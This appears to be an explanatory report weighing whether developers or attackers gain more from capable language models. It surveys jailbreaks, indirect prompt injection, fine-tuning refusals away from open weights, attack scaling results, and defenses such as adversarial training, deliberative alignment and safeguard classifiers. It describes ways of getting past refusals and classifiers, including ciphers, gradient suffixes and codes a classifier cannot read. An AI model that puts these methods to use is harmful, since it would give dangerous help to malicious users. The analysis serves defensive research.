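# Whether Developers or Attackers Gain More from Capable Models in Adversarial Robustness

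## What would it mean for developers or attackers to gain more from capable models?

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI model keeps to its intended behavior when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. Researchers first studied the problem in image classifiers, which an attacker could fool with small changes to a picture. The problem is more serious in language models, because they answer technical questions, write code and carry out tasks, and malicious users could do harm with some of that help. Developers therefore train their models to refuse certain requests, and attackers look for ways around the refusals. Both sides can use better models as AI improves, and it is not obvious which side gains more.

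Suppose a model has enough information about virology to guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such skills as dual-use because a model that can write a laboratory protocol, or work out why an experiment failed, is useful to both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a weapon. The developer trains the model to help the researcher and refuse the person who wants a weapon. The information stays in the model, so safety depends on how hard it is to get past the refusal.

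Developers can also limit who uses a model. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI would at first offer GPT-6 Cyber only to a small number of approved customers, out of concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks.

### How the attacks and defenses work

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes two reasons why handmade jailbreaks work. Some exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its safety training. Others put the request in a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training didn't cover, such as a language that is rare in the training data. A more capable model can interpret more forms of request, which can make it less robust unless its safety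 training expands at the same pace. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests to one model, so an attacker who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

The user is usually the victim of a prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads it for the user may follow them. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from instructions the user types in, and attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

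Researchers usually score attacks by their attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks, or of harmful requests attacked, that succeed under a stated budget. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, count only the cases that the model handled correctly before the attack, because otherwise errors it makes without any attack would be mistaken for a lack of robustness. The rate depends heavily on the budget. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once about 10% of the time, while an attacker with a hundred attempts against the same model does so about 63% of the time.

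Developers can defend a model with adversarial training, which means training it on attacks found against it so that it learns to resist them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the result as a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of failure before they can train against them, and attackers keep finding new ones. Developers can also use a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can stop a dangerous answer even after an attack on the main model has succeeded, but it uses extra computing power and some attacks get past it too.

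How much of this remains depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. With a closed model, only the developer holds the weights, and everyone else uses the model through a controlled service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. People usually modify a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset to change its behavior. A hospital might fine-tune a model to take medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the virology model to stop refusing requests.

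### Three things that "more capable" can change

Suppose the developer of the virology model releases a successor that is better at nearly everything. This affects robustness in at least three ways, and they don't all favor the same side.

The successor may learn more from robustness training, which would benefit whoever controls that training. After seeing a few disguised requests for weapons advice, a capable model may learn what they have in common and refuse requests in new disguises too, while a weaker model would learn to refuse only those few. Howe and colleagues found that larger models learn from fewer attack examples.

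The successor may also be better at attacking other models. In automated attack search, a model or agent proposes, tests and improves attacks with little human work, and a more capable model should do this better. Attackers can use this search, but developers can also run it on their own models before release and train on the attacks it finds. So the side that gains more is the one that searches more, searches first or does more with the results.

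A successful attack on a more capable model can also do more harm. Jailbreaking a model with school-level biology yields little that a library would not, but jailbreaking its successor might yield a working protocol. Howe and colleagues argue that the risks from attacks will increase as models become more capable. This increase is easy to miss because the attack success rate doesn't measure harm. Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the success rate, times the harm per success. If better training cuts the success rate from 2% to 1% while the harm per success triples, expected harm rises by half for the same number of attempts, even though robustness has doubled by the usual measure.

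A side's capability dividend is the extra robustness or attacking power it gains because models have become more capable. Both sides may gain at the same time, so evidence that models are getting more robust, or that attacks are getting better, is not enough to show which side gains more.

### What it means to capture the gain

A natural way to compare developers' and attackers' gains is by cost. For attackers, this means the cost per successful attack. If an attempt costs ten cents and one in a thousand works, a success costs $100. Against a well-defended model, the main expense may be skilled labor, so AISI measures how much expert effort its testers need to find a jailbreak.

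The defender has more kinds of expenses and losses than the attacker. They include computing power for adversarial training and for running classifiers, wages for people who hunt for weaknesses, and damage to the product. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) sorts that damage into refusals of harmless requests, lost reasoning ability and extra computation. The comparison should include all of these, because otherwise robustness would be trivial to achieve. The developer could have the virology model refuse every question about biology, including the vaccine lab's.

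A side gains more from capable models if the comparison between these two costs moves in its favor as models improve, even if the other side is still ahead. For example, attackers might succeed against every model on the market but have to work harder each year to do so, in which case developers are gaining more. Howe and colleagues make this idea testable. They fix an attack success rate and ask how much more computing power the attacker must use to maintain it when the defender doubles the computing power used for adversarial training. If the attacker must also double its computing power, neither side gains on the other, but if a smaller increase is enough, growth on both sides favors the attacker.

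One complication is that defenders must guard against a broad and changing range of threats, whereas an attacker may need only one way in, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, points out. Another is that a higher price deters attackers only if the payoff has not grown too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about AI and ordinary cybersecurity, cites earlier work by Herley on how attackers choose targets where a successful exploit is likely to be profitable. A jailbreak that costs ten times as much is still worth buying if the model behind it is a hundred times as useful to the buyer.

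### Why growth on both sides need not cancel out

The cost comparison has a longer history in military studies, where the offense-defense balance is the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing it. Some definitions treat this balance as a fixed ratio, so if $3 million of offense just beats $1 million of defense, then $6 million should just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this assumption is strong and often wrong, because the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

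One can model the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D. There are then two ways to measure the balance between them. The first is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success, so a higher number means an easier attack. The second is the attacker's expected success when the ratio between the two investments is fixed, say at one to one. Either measure can rise or fall as D grows.

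Of their examples, the closest to jailbreaking is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds them at random, one per unit of effort. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not also found it. The number of usable flaws that the attacker can expect is then

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

For a program with ten flaws, this works out as follows.

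| Defender's effort | Usable flaws for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort the attacker needs to expect one usable flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | no effort is enough |

At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so when both search more, the attacker finds more flaws that the defender has missed. Past the halfway point, the defender has found most of the flaws, and an attacker who keeps pace finds fewer and fewer that the defender missed. In the last column, raising the defender's budget from one unit to five increases the effort the attacker needs from 1.1 to 2, while raising it from five to nine increases that effort from 2 to 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in ground invasions, where defending half a border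 gives much less than half the protection of defending all of it.

The model also explains an older disagreement. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, had argued that defensive searching does little good because attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find. In the model, his argument is roughly right when effort is low and wrong when it is high.

More spending by both sides eventually favors defense only if the defender can, at some level of spending, cover every weak point, and if fully covering a point is enough to defend it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the first condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. If both sides double their missiles, about twice as many hit the ship, so more spending favors the attacker at every level.

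A model's refusals resemble the software in some ways and the ship in others. A developer who trains against every jailbreak that turns up is working through a list of flaws, and if a capable model generalizes well, training on one example may fix many of them. But the formula assumes a finite list and no new flaws, while the number of possible inputs to a language model is astronomically large and each new model may bring weaknesses of its own. A classifier that misses a fixed share of disguised requests is much like the missile case, because doubling the attempts doubles the successes. It will take evidence to settle which analogy fits better, and the two give opposite forecasts for the long run.

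Garfinkel and Dafoe also argue that if attackers and defenders search with similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. This could matter if both sides use the same few models for automated attack search. In a shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they argue that growth in an existing capability is much easier to forecast than the arrival of a new one, which limits the whole approach. For example, prompt injection became a serious problem when chatbots began to read web pages and act on what they read, and nobody could have predicted this from a curve fitted to jailbreaks of the older chatbots.

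### Three attackers with different access

"The attacker" has so far been one person, but what an attack costs depends heavily on what that person can touch.

An attacker who uses a closed service can only send inputs and read the replies, which NIST calls query access. The developer can screen each attempt with classifiers, record it, and close the account. Someone who plants a prompt injection may have even less access, controlling only a page that the model might read.

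A customer who can fine-tune through a service has more control over the model. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer trains the modified model and keeps it on its own servers. The customer might try to train away the model's refusals, but the developer can inspect the examples and keep using classifiers to screen the modified model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI announced in a May 2026 update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and no longer admitting new users. Active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a company email quoted in a customer's forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

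Finally, an attacker may have the model's weights, either by downloading an open-weight model or by stealing a closed one. (Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025.) NIST puts this attacker in the same class as the fine-tuning customer because both can change the model's parameters, but the two face very different levels of effort and risk. An attacker with the weights works in private, without a classifier or logs, and has no account to lose. They can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals while keeping its knowledge of virology. The developer cannot recall the weights or force anyone to install a fix.

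Whether developers or attackers gain more may therefore depend on the attacker's access. Against a user of a closed service, all three effects of capability matter, and the outcome depends on whether robustness training improves faster than attack search. Against a customer who fine-tunes the model, much depends on how well the developer screens the training data, which more capable models might well help with. Against someone who holds the weights, better robustness training may help very little if removing a refusal takes about the same effort however carefully the developer trained it. In that case, a new model mainly increases the harm each successful attack can do. The three cases also overlap. NIST notes that attacks developed on open weights can transfer to closed models, so easy access at one level can reduce the work an attacker has to do at another.

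## Do more capable models gain more from robustness training?

If developers gain from capable models through robustness training, that training should help strong models more than weak ones. Howe and colleagues ran the first large public test of this premise, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, and their results only partly support it. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but their training took more compute. For every model in the study, an attacker could offset the developer's added compute with a proportionally smaller increase in their own.

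### The experiment

Howe and colleagues measured capability by size. Most of their models come from Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text by the same procedure, so they differ almost only in size. The smallest has 7.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest has 11.6 billion. The team repeated much of the work on Qwen2.5, a newer and much stronger family from Alibaba, using models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

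The main tests are six classification tasks, each with two possible answers. In two, the model decides whether an email is spam or whether a movie review is positive. In two more, it picks the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations, which is the kind of judgment developers use to train chatbots. The last two are simple checks of whether two passwords match and which of two words is longer. A seventh task, for Qwen2.5 only, is closer to jailbreaking. The model receives harmful questions, and a second model judges whether an attack made the first one answer questions it had previously refused.

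Spam detection is very different from guarding knowledge of virology, but it allows a fair comparison across model sizes because the smallest and largest Pythia models perform similarly without an attack, classifying about 98% and 99% of emails correctly. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, however, refused only 56% of the harmful questions without an attack, while the largest refused 98%.

All three attacks add a short string of text to the input. One chooses the string at random. The second, a gradient attack, uses the model's own weights to work out which changes push it toward the wrong answer. The third builds up a string piece by piece, using only the model's outputs. For most of the adversarial training, the team used the gradient attack, in a loop with four steps:

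1. Attack the current model on some of the training texts, and add 200 attacked texts to a growing pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts to train on. Up to 800 come from the pool, with a preference for recent attacks and for those the model handles worst, and the rest are ordinary texts.
3. Train the model to give the correct answer to all of them.
4. Make the attack stronger and start again.

The ordinary texts preserve the model's performance on its original task. The attack has to get stronger because the original version hardly ever succeeds after a few rounds. The team trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five so that each size used a similar amount of compute.

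### Size alone is an unreliable defense

Before any adversarial training, larger Pythia models were often more robust, but not consistently. On movie reviews, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when models compared the lengths of words. The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Size helped somewhat on movie reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

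Some of the variation in robustness between models is due to chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early post on the project, compared several snapshots of the same model from the last 3% of its pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text. The researchers adapted each snapshot to the same task and attacked it. The snapshots differed widely in robustness, even when they were nearly identical in other ways. This chance variation could affect robustness more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

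The attacker's results are far more regular. If p is the attack success rate and C is the compute spent on an attack, the results for each model lie close to a line of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a × log(C) + b

While p is small, this means p grows roughly as C to the power a. With a = 1, doubling the attacker's compute raises a 1% success rate to about 2%. With a = 0.5, it raises the rate to about 1.4%. Larger models often have a slightly smaller a, so each doubling helps attackers a little less against them. But attackers who used more compute succeeded more often against every model.

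Results from 2026 are about as mixed. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three sizes of a reward model, a model that scores a chatbot's answers during training. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three had been adversarially trained. One attack, which inserts extra sentences, worked better as the models got larger, while the middle model, with 3 billion parameters, was generally the most robust.

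*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) suggests the opposite. It covers 21 pretrained models that had to learn a task from examples in a prompt that an attacker had tampered with. Within one family, a robustness score rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.59 at 3 billion, then fell slightly at 7 billion. The overall trend partly reflects whether a model can do the task at all, because models that failed even with a clean prompt scored close to zero for robustness. Howe and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only cases that the model got right before the attack.

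Unlike those two studies, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against jailbreaks. It measured how much computation an attacker needs to get harmful answers to half of the requests in a standard set. A gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen2.5 chat model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. Much of that increase comes from running a larger model rather than from greater resistance to the attack, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each step of the attack takes proportionally more computation.

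Model size helped little against low-effort attacks. An attacker with a handful of known jailbreak templates succeeded within ten tries on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% to the largest. Few attackers would run a gradient search when templates work this well, so the template result matters more for ordinary misuse.

### Fewer examples, more compute

Adversarial training improves robustness much more, and more steadily, than increasing model size does. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared the two on movie reviews. A roughly thirtyfold increase in pretraining compute cut the success rate of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training cut it from 95% to 2%, using less than 2% as much compute as pretraining.

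Larger models also needed fewer examples. Before robustness training, more than half of the attacks on the spam task succeeded against almost every model. After five rounds of training (5,000 texts), a fairly weak version of the gradient attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against models of every size, and at most 1% of the time against the three largest models tested. On these tasks, the training required compute but did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts.

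The larger models were more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient, because the compute needed to process each text grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If a model with ten times the parameters needs only a third as many examples to reach the same robustness, its training still takes more than three times as much compute. When Howe and colleagues plot robustness against the number of training rounds, the large models come out ahead, but the small models do when they plot the same results against total compute.

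Which of these matters more depends on whether the developer is short of examples or compute. If skilled people have to write each attack by hand, examples are scarcer than compute. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* identifies this as the situation where larger models appear to have the greatest advantage. If software can produce attacks by the thousand, compute is the limit and the advantage shrinks. Better automated attack search could therefore reduce this part of the developer's gain from more capable models, even when the developer runs the search.

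When Howe and colleagues measure robustness training as a share of each model's pretraining compute, all the sizes within a family improve at about the same rate. The larger Pythia models start out more robust and remain so, but the gap doesn't grow. Among the Qwen2.5 models, even that initial advantage is hard to see when the attack is stronger than the one used in training. So after the same relative amount of training, a larger model is usually more robust because it started that way, not because it gained more from the training.

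### Attacks that differ from the training attacks

Howe and colleagues changed the attack after training to test whether larger models also resist attacks they weren't trained on.

The mildest change doubled the number of search steps in the gradient attack. The protection carried over to this stronger version for models of every size.

During training, the added text always came at the end of the input. The team next inserted it 90% of the way through. A person would barely notice the difference, but many of the smaller models did badly. The large Pythia models kept improving against the relocated attack as training continued, while some of the small ones stopped improving and the smallest movie-review model got worse. Presumably it had learned little more than to ignore the last few words. Harder tasks seem to require larger models, since the smallest Qwen2.5 model coped with the relocated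 attack on spam but not on the harder harmlessness task. These results are the study's best evidence that more capable models gain more from the same training.

The extra benefit that larger models get from robustness training doesn't extend very far. In a third test, Howe and colleagues trained models against random strings and then used the gradient attack on them. In the 2024 version of the paper, the attack success rate fell below 50% for only one model of any size across two tasks. Small models gained more from this training than large ones did. The researchers suspect that small models learn a crude rule for spotting odd endings, while large models need more sophisticated attacks to learn from. Random text is also a far weaker attack than a gradient search, so the test can't separate the effect of facing a new kind of attack from that of facing a stronger one.

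*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* had reported the opposite pattern on this test, with clear protection only in the larger models. But that earlier gradient attack was much weaker, using 10 search steps where the later test used 128. A stronger attack can apparently reverse a finding about which models generalize.

For the virology model in the earlier example, this suggests that training on one family of disguised requests would help a capable successor resist close variants. It gives little reason to expect protection against quite different methods.

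### How much an attacker must spend to keep up

To see which side gains as both spend more, Howe and colleagues plot one side's compute against the other's. The horizontal axis shows the compute that the developer puts into adversarial training. The vertical axis shows how much compute an attacker then needs, per attacked text, to reach a success rate of 2%. Both are shares of the compute that went into pretraining the model, and both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal multiples. A straight line on such a plot has the form

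A = k × D^s

where A is attack compute, D is defense compute, s is the slope of the line and k sets its height. A slope of 1 means that neither side gains on the other, and a slope below 1 favors the attacker.

Howe and colleagues plot the slopes but don't give their values. All of them are below 1, in the main results and the appendix, for both model families. If the slope were 0.5, a developer who quadrupled its defense compute would only double the compute an attacker needs, because the square root of four is two. The table shows how quickly this gap grows.

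| Increase in defense compute | Increase in attacker's cost at slope 0.5 | At slope 0.8 | At slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 40 times | 100 times |

Earlier accounts of the project were more favorable to defenders. In the 2024 talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, described a slope of about 1, meaning that a developer who wants attackers to spend twice as much has to spend twice as much on adversarial training (Gleave, 2024). The 2024 version of the paper, which used a success rate of 5% instead of 2%, found a slope of roughly 1 for small models on spam and less than 1 on movie reviews. The published version found that attackers have the advantage in every case.

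Yet the same paper suggests that defenders might have the advantage in the long run. This is possible because the slope only describes what happens when a developer puts more adversarial training into one model. Building a larger model moves the whole line up, which means a higher k. Suppose a model with ten times the parameters has twice the k. If the developer uses the same share of pretraining compute for defense, defense takes ten times as much compute as before. The attacker needs twenty times as much, with a factor of ten from the larger target and a factor of two from the higher k. At a slope of 0.5, a developer who kept the old model would have to quadruple its adversarial training to double the attacker's compute relative to pretraining.

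Howe and colleagues saw the lines move up as models grew. If this continues, they argue, a sufficiently large and well-trained model will eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. But the plots stop at 6.7 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen2.5, and at 2.6 billion on movie reviews. In the 2024 version, an attack still took orders of magnitude less compute than the training. The distance to the crossing point depends on how fast the lines keep rising. If each tenfold increase in model size raised k tenfold, three increases would close a thousandfold gap. If each only doubled k, it would take ten increases, and the model would have to be an impractical ten billion times larger.

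The forecast also assumes that attackers keep using the same methods. A better search method would lower every line in the plots, and a better training method would raise them. The plots don't include how much an attacker gains from a successful attack. In 2024, Gleave thought that bigger models were harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, which left the balance roughly unchanged.

### A one-off cost against a repeated one

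The comparison is too hard on defenders in one respect. A developer does adversarial training once, and it protects every later query to the model, but Howe and colleagues count the compute an attacker needs for a single text. The defender's compute includes searching for 200 attacks per round, or 12,000 for a model trained for 60 rounds, which very likely takes far more compute than one attack.

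Suppose a developer spends $100,000 on adversarial training, after which each successful attack costs $10. A single attack is 10,000 times cheaper than the training, but if attackers need a new search for every harmful request, their combined spending will match the developer's after 10,000 successes and exceed it after that. A popular service could reach that number quickly, while a small one might never reach it, so adversarial training is a better bargain for developers with many users.

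Attackers can spread their costs too. If someone spends $10,000 to find a universal jailbreak and people use it for 100,000 requests, each request costs ten cents. Howe and colleagues optimized each attack for one text, which makes the attacks strong but leaves out this saving. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested another way to reuse attacks. They developed gradient attacks on an open model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed model whose weights an attacker couldn't see. The attacks succeeded on 15% of the requests within ten tries. This rate is modest, but the attacker does almost no searching on the target model.

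So the slope alone doesn't show whether developers or attackers need fewer resources overall. That also depends on how many harmful requests each search can be used for and how long a shared jailbreak works before the developer trains against it.

The absolute cost of an attack matters as well as how much it grows. Howe and colleagues noted in 2024 that a hundredfold increase means something very different for an attack that costs one cent than for one that costs $10,000. The first attack would then cost a dollar, which would deter hardly anyone, while the second would cost a million dollars, which would rule out nearly everyone except governments and large criminal groups. Once breaking into a model costs as much as training a similar one without safeguards, more robustness makes no difference to an attacker who can afford either, because they can train their own.

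### Why the pattern fades across real products

Even if larger models end up more robust after the same training, the most capable products on the market are not necessarily the hardest to attack. AISI and the security company Gray Swan AI held a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. AISI compared each model's robustness in the competition with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, and found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.097).

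In a straight-line fit, differences in GPQA score account for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² < 0.1). The trend is slightly upward, as Davies (2025) noted in *State of Jailbreaks* when presenting the same plot for AISI. Davies said people had once expected smarter models simply to understand a situation well enough not to give harmful help, but that this had not turned out to be the main source of progress.

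This result doesn't contradict Howe and colleagues. Their Pythia experiment gave every model the same kind of training, whereas each model in the competition came with whatever robustness work its developer chose to do, and developers differ enormously in how much they invest in it.

Uneven use of robustness training can hide how much it helps more capable models. Suppose, as an invented example, that training cuts the success rate of attacks from 60% to 30% on a weak model and from 50% to 10% on a strong one. The strong model benefits more, with a drop of 40 percentage points instead of 30. But if only the weak model's developer uses this training, attacks succeed 30% of the time against the weak model and 50% against the strong one, so the more capable product looks less robust. Across many such products, the correlation between capability and robustness could be close to zero, or even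 negative, although every developer would benefit from training and those with strong models would benefit most.

The R² of 0.097 is therefore good evidence against the idea that models become more robust just by becoming more capable, but weak evidence about what training can achieve. AISI attributes robustness mostly to the effort and money a company puts into its defenses, which fits the fortyfold rise in expert effort that it measured between two models released six months apart. GPQA is also a narrow measure of capability, and Davies called it flawed.

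AISI adds a case in which greater capability can reduce robustness. If the main model learns a language or code that a weaker safeguard classifier can't read, an attacker can use it to get past the classifier. A developer who improves only the main model may therefore make the whole product easier to attack.

### From small classifiers to large chatbots

The best evidence that robustness training helps comes from models that are tiny by the standards of 2026. Most of them choose between two answers, whereas a chatbot can give harmful help in countless forms. The results may still apply fairly directly to safeguard classifiers, which do much the same job as the harmlessness classifiers in the study. For chatbots, Gleave guessed that enough adversarial training should eliminate attacks that use strings of odd text, but that jailbreaks closer to social engineering might become more effective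 as models learn more of the chance associations in their training data.

The study also tested only one defense, in what Gleave called roughly its simplest possible form. Nobody knows whether developers' other methods have steeper slopes.

None of the 2026 comparisons across model sizes repeats the central experiment of giving small and large chatbots the same adversarial training and comparing their gains. But Ehghaghi and colleagues show that further training can make a chatbot less robust. They attacked Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of its training. Jailbreak templates succeeded within ten tries on every request to the version with only pretraining. The success rate fell to 50% after training on example answers, then rose to 67% after training on people's preferences between answers and to 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.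 The last two stages, which are meant to make the model more useful, undid most of the protection it had gained from training on example answers.

The same researchers also compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra reinforcement learning for safety. After this training, an attacking model that kept rewriting its requests succeeded 75% of the time, down from 98%. Templates succeeded 83% of the time, down from 86%, but the gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would have missed this increase.

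## How do closed-model developers turn capability into protection, and how well has it worked?

Developers who keep their models' weights private can add other defenses to robustness training. They can let a model think longer about each request, use other models to check inputs and outputs, ban customers, fix weaknesses after release and decide who gets which abilities. Some of these defenses improve because the model improves, while others rely on every request passing through the developer's servers and would protect a weak model about as well. Only the first kind gives developers a direct gain from capability, though whether they can use that gain often depends on their control of the service.

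### Training a model to reason about its rules

Older safety training showed a model many examples of good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules behind them. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to teach the model the rules themselves. It applies to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, and it has two stages:

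1. A reasoning model receives requests together with the relevant safety rules and works out its answers by referring to those rules. A second model, which also has the rules, discards the poor examples. The developer then deletes the rules from the requests and trains the model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules and apply them without a reminder.
2. The model practices on more requests through reinforcement learning. A judge model that has the rules scores the answers but doesn't see the chain of thought, because scoring the reasoning might teach the model to write reasoning that only looks good.

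Nobody has to write example answers by hand. In one case from the paper, a user hid a request in a simple cipher. The model decoded it, noted in its chain of thought that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. Ordinary safety training often fails to catch disguises like this, but a model that reasons about its rules can apply them to whatever it decodes. An increase in capability that makes a new attack possible may therefore also help the model resist it.

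Guan and colleagues reported fewer successful jailbreaks and fewer refusals of harmless requests, whereas most defenses improve one and worsen the other. The method depends mainly on the model's capability. A developer could train an open-weight model the same way, but couldn't stop anyone from training the rules out.

OpenAI's later models suggest that this gain doesn't come automatically with capability. In July 2026 the company released GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resisted multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as the less capable GPT-5.5 when no classifiers protected either model. On the most severe biology requests, Sol gave safe responses 94.3% of the time, slightly down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. But it answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%.

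The next model, GPT-6 Astra, improved much more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol, so the share that got through fell nearly fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits new robustness training. Astra is also far more capable than Sol, so some of the improvement could come from capability, or from capable models learning more from the new training. Finding out would require giving Sol the same training.

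Prompt injection results are similarly mixed. On one set of known attacks against models that search the web and call other software, GPT-5.1 resisted 42% of the time, GPT-5.4 about 70% and Sol 91%. But Terra, a cheaper and less capable version of GPT-5.6, did better than Sol, at nearly 95%. Developers can train against known attacks, so rising scores on a fixed set may partly reflect that training.

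### Spending more reasoning on each request

A developer can also make a finished reasoning model think longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied how much computing power the models used for reasoning and how much effort the attacker made. They didn't adversarially train the models for the tasks or tell them what form the attack would take.

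In one task, the model solved an arithmetic problem while the attacker added text to make it give a particular wrong answer. In another, it answered questions using web pages in which the attacker had planted instructions. In many of the tests, the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer. Attackers could compensate with more effort, but the effort required grew as the model's reasoning time increased.

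Zaremba and colleagues also found exceptions. Extra reasoning helped much less with some harmful requests because, unlike arithmetic problems, which have one right answer, the rules about what the model may say are often ambiguous. For example, a question about toxins could come from a student or a poisoner, and more reasoning may not reveal which. Attackers could also target the reasoning itself. Some inputs made the model reason less than usual, which removed the protection. Others caused long, unproductive reasoning, which the researchers called "nerd sniping", and the extra computation didn't make the model any safer.

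This defense depends on the model's reasoning ability and on control over how much it reasons. The developer of a closed model can set a minimum amount of reasoning, but someone who runs the weights privately can reduce it.

Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning uses more computing power on every request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a developer who doubles the reasoning on all of them also lengthens 9,999 answers that needed no protection. Finding the suspicious requests first and using the extra computing power only on those is more efficient, and the newest safeguard classifiers work roughly this way.

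### Classifiers that check the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. The system uses a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content it should allow and block. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and the developer trains two classifiers on them. One classifier checks what the user sends, and the other checks the main model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

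Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be a commercial product, so the team built a more lenient version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The new classifiers cut the success rate of these attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary customer requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%.

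Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025. Within a week, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 4.4% figure was a good guide to how the system handled a large batch of prepared attacks, but it did not predict what a few determined people could do with several days and a prize to win.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest published version, which needs much less computing power overall. The earlier output classifier saw answers without the questions, and attackers had exploited this by making answers look harmless on their own. The new classifier reads the question and answer together, which is more reliable but takes more computing power. A very small classifier therefore screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to the larger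 one. The small classifier is a probe, meaning it reads the main model's internal activity instead of its text.

This arrangement uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full classifier on everything. It adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model and refuses about 0.05% of ordinary requests. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, though one did find a serious vulnerability.

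Developers need to control the service to enforce classifiers, because someone who runs the weights can leave the classifiers out. Capability also helps, because a better language model can write more varied training examples and probes draw on the main model's internal activity. A probe should also be harder to evade with a language or code that only the main model can interpret, since it reads that activity after the model has interpreted the message.

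OpenAI adopted a similar design for GPT-5.6. In Sol and Terra, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity. If they detect a likely harmful answer, the system pauses the answer while another model checks it. On deliberately difficult test cases, OpenAI's full monitoring system flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology conversations and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity ones.

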